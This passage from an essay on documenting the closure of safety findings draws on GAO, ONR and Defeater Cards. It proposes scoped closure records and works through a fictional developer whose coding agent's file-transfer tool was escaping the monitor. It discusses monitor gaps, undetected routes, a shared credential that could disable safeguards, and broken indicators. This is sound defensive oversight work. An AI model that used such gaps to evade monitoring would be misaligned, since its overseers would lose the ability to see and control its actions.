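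The number of open recommendations can stay the same even as some are closed. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security had 39 priority recommendations in May 2025. The department implemented five, and GAO closed two others as no longer valid. In July 2026, GAO added seven more, bringing the total back to 39.

GAO also keeps a list of government operations that are especially vulnerable to waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement, or that need transformation. To leave this list, an area has to satisfy five criteria, which GAO's *High Risk List* sets out:

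- **Leadership commitment:** senior leaders strongly support the work.
- **Capacity:** the agency has the people and resources to resolve the risk.
- **Action plan:** the plan defines the root cause and the solutions.
- **Monitoring:** a programme independently checks that the corrective measures work and will last.
- **Demonstrated progress:** the agency can show progress in carrying out the measures and resolving the risk.

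GAO rates each criterion as met, partially met or not met. "Met" means no significant action remains for that criterion, according to an earlier report in GAO's *High-Risk Series*.

Federal cybersecurity shows why the separate judgement matters. The 2025 edition of GAO's *High-Risk Series* reports that agencies had implemented, or GAO had closed, 3,623 of the 4,387 recommendations (83%) GAO had made in this area since 2010. Yet cybersecurity stayed on the high-risk list, and its rating had not changed since 2023. GAO said the government was not keeping pace with evolving threats. In IT management, 75% of GAO's recommendations since 2010 were no longer open, but the area's rating had fallen.

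These mostly concern good management rather than physical safety, and the 83% includes both implemented recommendations and ones GAO closed for other reasons. But they show that an auditor can close thousands of items and still keep the area open. Some areas do eventually improve enough for GAO to remove or narrow them, as it has with about 53% of those it has ever listed.

### ONR passes unfinished matters to the next stage

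The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can assess a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site or an operator, so some questions can't be answered at that stage. ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) divides the significant unresolved matters into two groups. A "GDA issue" is a serious but resolvable problem, and ONR will not consider allowing safety-related construction until it is resolved. An "Assessment Finding" is a matter on which the general case is sufficient but more evidence is needed later, perhaps because it depends on the site or the operator's choices. The company that receives the site licence must resolve it.

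In January 2022, ONR finished assessing the UK HPR1000, a reactor proposed for Bradwell-on-Sea in Essex. ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) reports that inspectors raised 56 observations about potential shortfalls and considered all of them adequately addressed. They also recorded 243 Assessment Findings. ONR judged that the design could be built and operated in an acceptably safe way, subject to site-specific assessment and the resolution of those findings. It also disclosed that its inspectors had sampled the developer's roughly 3,400 submissions.

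The inspectors had to judge whether the unfinished matters undermined the conclusion. In a report on one part of the assessment, ONR recorded 22 findings and the inspector's judgement that they did not undermine the design. Without that judgement, readers would have to work out for themselves whether the design was acceptable.

Under ONR's guidance, its acceptance of a design also expires after ten years. If important new information emerges, ONR has to consider whether the acceptance is still valid. If a design change affects the original assessment, ONR may reassess the affected parts.

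The weakness of this format is that the future licensee may not exist when ONR assigns it the findings. The Environment Agency assessed the same reactor's environmental protection and addressed this problem in *Management systems for the UK HPR1000 design*. The document's only finding was that the future operator must develop arrangements for managing the commitments, findings, requirements and assumptions it inherits.

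### Defeater Cards

None of the three formats has a standard place for how reliable a fix is. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a form that does. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and arranged them under the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. Four fields come under "how":

- **Monitoring and mitigation:** what people are doing about the defeater or how they are watching it.
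- **Reliability and validity:** why anyone should expect the mitigation to work, and how to confirm it.
- **Limitations:** where the mitigation does not apply, and any disagreements between reviewers.
- **Residual risks:** what remains afterwards.

One sample card concerns a drone that flies out of its operator's sight. The safety case claimed that the drone reliably detects nearby aircraft because it combines several sensors. But glare or cloud can make the sensors disagree, and the drone then alternates between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The proposed mitigation stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. The card has the status "Open" and lists these limitations and residual risks: some drones cannot use this mitigation, the drone may still miss an aircraft, and several sensors may degrade at once.

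The second card is about a circuit made of DNA that has to register the order in which chemical inputs arrive. Its status is "Mitigated", but a reader who saw only the status would miss the warnings on the card that the mitigation does not address long-term storage and that timing errors could build up when someone connects several circuits.

A completed field can still be uninformative. The drone card's reliability field reports that variation across 50 flights stayed within expected limits and that results agreed well with human labels. It does not give the number of aircraft the drone missed after the mitigation, which a reviewer would most want to know.

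Gohar and colleagues, who designed the cards, say the cards helped users write explanations that reviewers could understand, but this is their own impression from two case studies. They have published twelve more cards, covering seven systems, and leave user studies to future work.

### Seven fields for a scoped closure

A scoped closure is one recorded with its limits. The seven-field format below is a synthesis, not a published standard. The last column shows which fields have a basis in published guidance or proposals.

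| Field | Error it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim closed | Treating a repaired fault as a controlled hazard | Published: the affected claim in the cards of Gohar and colleagues |
| Systems and versions covered | Applying an old result to a new model or another tool | Published: the same cards, and the link to a specific design in ONR's guidance |
| Evidence and who checked it | Closing a finding on a plan or on the repairer's word | Published: the NRC's inspection rules and GAO's monitoring criterion |
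| Dependencies relied on | Counting the same protection twice | Partly published: the cards record assumptions, but the list of shared parts is synthesis |
| Areas not examined | Mistaking an absence of findings for a good result | Synthesis, extending the cards' field for limitations |
| Remaining risk and who accepted it | Leaving a risk in place without anyone deciding to | Published: the cards record the risk, and the UK Ministry of Defence requires a named person to accept responsibility |
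| Event or date that reopens it | Relying on a closure after its evidence has gone out of date | Partly published: ONR does this for whole designs, but a date on every closure is synthesis |

The fifth field should list only the unexamined items that a reader might reasonably assume the closure covers, since a complete list would be endless. For a repaired tool connection, these include other connections of the same kind.

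If an unexamined area needs work, it also needs its own finding, with an owner. Otherwise it will be recorded only under an item that is already closed, where few people will look. The closure record can name the new finding, as the NTSB names the recommendation that replaces a superseded one.

### Finding 17, written twice

After the fictional developer's engineer rerouted the file-transfer tool's traffic, the log might have contained this entry:

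*Finding 17. File-transfer tool not monitored. Fixed, closed.*

This is accurate, but a manager could easily take it to mean that the company now monitors the coding agent properly. Suppose the engineer's 300 clean test transfers included large files sent at busy times. A scoped record might read:

| Field | Entry for finding 17 |
|---|---|
| Claim closed | Traffic from the coding agent's file-transfer tool reaches the monitor |
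| Covers | Version 3.2 of the tool, with the monitor as configured on 12 March |
| Evidence and checker | 300 test transfers, all received. An engineer from another team compared the tool's records with the monitor's |
| Relies on | The shared monitor and the administrator's credential |
| Not examined | 16 of the 20 tool connections (new finding 41); transfers before the fix (new finding 42); whether an employee responds to alerts at night |
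| Remaining risk | The monitor may miss up to 1% of transfers, or 20 a day. Alerts about the other two agents now arrive up to 6 minutes late. The head of operations accepts both until 30 June |
| Reopens | When anyone changes the tool, the monitor or the agent's model; when the tool's count of transfers differs from the monitor's; or on 30 June |

Writing the second version could change the decision, because nobody reading the first would notice that there was anything to accept. After reading the second, the head of operations might refuse to accept up to 20 unmonitored transfers a day and ask for a longer test first.

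The scoped record also shows that the repair affected the other two agents. The head of operations can accept the slower alerts only if that person has authority over payments as well as software. If not, whoever is responsible for payments has to sign too.

### From separate records to a portfolio summary

If every record uses the same names for the same things, a program can sort them by dependency and by unexamined area. For findings 17, 23 and 31, the old log would produce the summary "3 of 3 closed". The scoped records would produce something like this:

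| Item | Type | Findings that list it | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model that judges payments | Dependency | 23, 31 | Both safeguards may miss the same fraud, so finding 31 is open again |
| Administrator's credential | Dependency | 17, 23, 31 | Nobody has tested whether an intruder could use it to switch off both safeguards |
| Shared monitor | Dependency | 17, 23 | Works, but slower than before |
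| 16 tool connections | Not examined | 17 | Finding 41, with an owner |
| Transfers before the fix | Not examined | 17 | Finding 42, with an owner |
| Night-time response to alerts | Not examined | 17, 23 | No finding and no owner |

The last row is the most useful. The people who closed findings 17 and 23 were both right to treat the night-time response as outside their task, but someone has to read the records together to see that nobody is responsible for it. Management can then order a night drill before deciding whether to keep the agents running for the next quarter.

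The dependency rows contain the same kind of information as the dependency matrix, but each team supplies its own part as it closes a finding. The unexamined areas add some detail to the coverage figure. The summary can also add up the remaining risks wherever the records use the same unit. Like the matrix, it can't include anything that every team overlooked.

### Dynamic safety cases

Someone has to notice when a condition for reopening a closure occurs. A dynamic safety case automates part of this monitoring by connecting claims to measurements of the running system. Denney, Pai and Habli used the term in a 2015 paper on keeping a safety case valid throughout a system's life. For each claim, engineers choose an indicator, set a limit, and decide what to do if the indicator crosses it, such as reopening the claim, restricting the system or stopping it.

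For finding 17, the indicator could be the difference between the number of transfers the tool makes and the number the monitor receives, with a limit of zero. If the connection fails completely, the developer will find out the same day instead of at the next review. The indicator also keeps producing evidence. If the two counts match for three days, the monitor has received 6,000 transfers without a loss, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below 0.05%. That upper bound is 20 times lower than the one from the 300 tests, and it comes from real use. It assumes that the tool counts its own transfers correctly and that those three days were typical.

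Indicators have three limitations. The first is that they cover only changes that somebody anticipated. Gohar and colleagues criticize existing continuous assurance systems for this, since those systems depend on triggers specified in advance. If the coding agent starts sending files through a route that neither count includes, the counts will still match.

A broken indicator can also look like good news. While Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off, for example, a count of flagged messages would have stayed at zero. Engineers can detect such failures by sending a harmless test signal every day and raising an alarm if it does not arrive.

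Finally, indicators provide little information about rare events, so the developer still has to stage serious alerts to test the response.

### Objections to detailed records

The most common worry is that people will fill in the fields with boilerplate. The Nimrod's hazard log had fields for every hazard, but many hazards remained open or unclassified. Gohar and colleagues warn that people may document trivial defeaters and leave out serious ones, which would turn the cards into a compliance exercise. They suggest formal criteria for completeness, automatic use of failure records, and outside assessment.

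A reviewer can also test an entry by asking whether it would still be true if pasted into another record. "Some areas may not have been fully examined" would be true in any record, so it is useless. "16 of the 20 tool connections" is specific enough that someone could check it and find it wrong. Reviewers can then pick a few records at random and try to reproduce the evidence.

If a full record takes half an hour, 400 findings take 200 hours, and tired staff will start to copy and paste boilerplate. The developer could instead write full records only for the 40 findings that matter most to the top claim. For the other 360, it could record just the claim, the evidence and the condition for reopening. If each of these short records takes five minutes, the total falls to 50 hours. Someone could still put an important finding in the wrong group, so an outsider should check how the developer sorted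 them.

A scoped record can make closure easier, because the engineer has to prove only a narrow claim and can move everything else to other findings. Some people object that nothing will ever close, but the three public bodies show that this doesn't have to happen. ONR accepted a reactor design with 243 findings outstanding, and the NTSB even closes recommendations that the recipient rejected.

The objection is stronger for reopening. Suppose 25 of the developer's 40 main closures make claims about how a model behaves, and the developer replaces the model four times a year. Those closures would need 100 rechecks a year, but if engineers can automate the tests for 20 of the closures, only 20 rechecks a year need a person. Indicators add to the work. If 40 indicators each gave one false alarm a year, staff would get a false alarm almost every week and might learn to ignore the alarms. When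 a developer can't keep up with its rechecks, the cause is the pace of change, and marking the findings permanently closed would only hide the problem.

The third objection is that a long record dilutes accountability. When the form names an engineer, a checker and several managers, each may assume that one of the others has thought about the danger. A manager can also use a list of caveats to avoid blame, by later claiming to have warned everybody. Both are good reasons to have one person with the power to stop the system decide about each remaining risk. The checker vouches only for the evidence. If a risk affects areas that no single manager controls, somebody more senior has to decide.

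Gohar and colleagues want Defeater Cards to record reviewers' expertise but not their identities, to protect their privacy. That is reasonable for people who raise doubts, but the person who accepts the residual risk should be named, and the template has no field for this.

### Do such records improve decisions?

There are good reasons to expect they would, but the evidence so far is weak. Gohar and colleagues did not compare decisions made with and without their cards. The NTSB and ONR documents explain how the two bodies classify their findings, but that is not evidence that other classifications lead to worse decisions.

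GAO comes closest to claiming results. It attributes nearly $759 billion in financial benefits over 19 years to efforts on high-risk areas, but those benefits come from everything that agencies and Congress did, not from the format of the list. GAO also credits five practices with the progress that got areas off the list. This is partly circular, because the practices align with the criteria GAO uses to decide which areas to remove. To show that the practices led to the progress, GAO would also have to look for them in areas that made no progress. Similarly, investigators cannot learn how dangerous weak closures are by studying only accidents.

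A developer could test, at fairly low cost, whether scoped records improve decisions. Two groups of managers would review the same 40 closed findings, one group with only the word "closed" and the other with scoped records, and decide whether to keep the system in service. The experiment would use two versions of the portfolio, one in which several safeguards share a dangerous dependency and one that is safe. The safe version is essential because detailed records might simply make managers nervous. The records would improve decisions only if managers who read them rejected the dangerous portfolio more often without also rejecting the safe one.
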